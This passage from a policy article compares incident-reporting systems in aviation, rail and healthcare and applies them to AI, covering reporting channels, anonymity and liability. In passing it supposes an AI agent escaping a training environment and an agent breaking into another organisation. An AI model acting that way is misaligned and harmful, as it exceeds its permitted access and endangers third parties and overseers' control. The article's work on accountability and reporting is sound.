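| Purpose | Learning or accountability | NASA's aviation system is for learning |
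| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others, to a company, government or independent body | Doctors, farm workers and poison centres all report harm from pesticides |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or violations of rights | Most safety systems don't accept reports about rights |
| How far the danger has developed | From a hidden hazard to a near-miss or actual harm | Nuclear power and aviation accept reports of hazards |
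| Duty to report | Compulsory or voluntary | Device makers must report malfunctions |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes pilots' names |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, an audit or a penalty | The National Transportation Safety Board investigates but can't punish |

Who should receive a report depends partly on whether reporting is compulsory. A regulator that can fine companies is well placed to make them report serious harm, but a mechanic may not want to tell it about his own mistake. Eight of the nine industries use more than an independent database, and several run separate systems for different groups of people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, dispatchers and airport staff.

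Copying a successful reporting system isn't enough to get companies to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a scheme modelled on the aviation one, with a similar promise of confidentiality and NASA again as the neutral operator. But only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it didn't work.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI either. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. AI engineers would also have less incentive to report than pilots, who do so partly to avoid losing their licences. Engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so protection from dismissal would matter more to them than a promise from a regulator.

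It would also be harder to keep reporters anonymous in AI than in aviation, where any of thousands of crews could have reported a confusing runway. A report about an agent escaping from a particular kind of training environment might identify one company, and perhaps a team of ten people.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes using three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, voluntary reports would cover other events, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own channel. All three channels would collect the same minimum set of facts and use a standard system for classifying incidents, which agencies could adapt to their own fields. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases and recommend changes.

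CSET bases its proposal partly on healthcare, where it found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. The hospital figures support its argument for more than one channel, though a channel open to everyone would also attract ordinary product complaints. CSET also suggests collecting some data automatically. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal for AI agents, because automatic records don't depend on an employee recognising an incident and deciding to report it. Somebody still has to look at the records and have the authority to act, as the Washington collision showed.

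### Candour and liability

The strongest case for protecting people who report mistakes is that punishing them may stop anyone else from coming forward. Wei and Heim find that people and companies commonly cite fear of liability and legal uncertainty as reasons for not reporting. That fear also affects whether developers would disclose near-misses. US federal guidance makes such disclosure voluntary.

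Victims have a claim to the same information. The woman in San Francisco needed to know what the car had done after it hit her, and a rule that kept Cruise's records secret to encourage candour would have protected the company and left her without that information. Court cases don't always make such facts public. Wei and Heim point out that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects. A settlement may compensate the victim fairly but leave other customers unaware of the defect.

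Aviation deals with much of this conflict by protecting people who report some events but not others. A pilot can report an honest mistake in confidence, but loses that protection if there has been an accident or a crime. The protection waives only the FAA's penalties, so it doesn't generally shield pilots from lawsuits. It also applies only to individuals, so an airline can't use a pilot's report to excuse itself from fixing a dangerous aircraft.

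AI rules could follow the same division. An engineer should not lose their job for admitting that they left a test environment connected to the internet. The same reasoning supports keeping near-miss reports out of court, as suggested for California. But if an agent has already broken into another organisation, the developer should have to tell the victim and the authority what happened, and should get no immunity for the harm.

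The protection should also depend on the quality of the report. A company that doesn't know the cause could say so and correct its account later, as Anthropic did. A company that leaves out something its staff already know should lose the protection. Investigators can check for omissions by comparing the report with internal messages from the same day, which is how Cruise's lawyers established that more than 100 people knew about the dragging.
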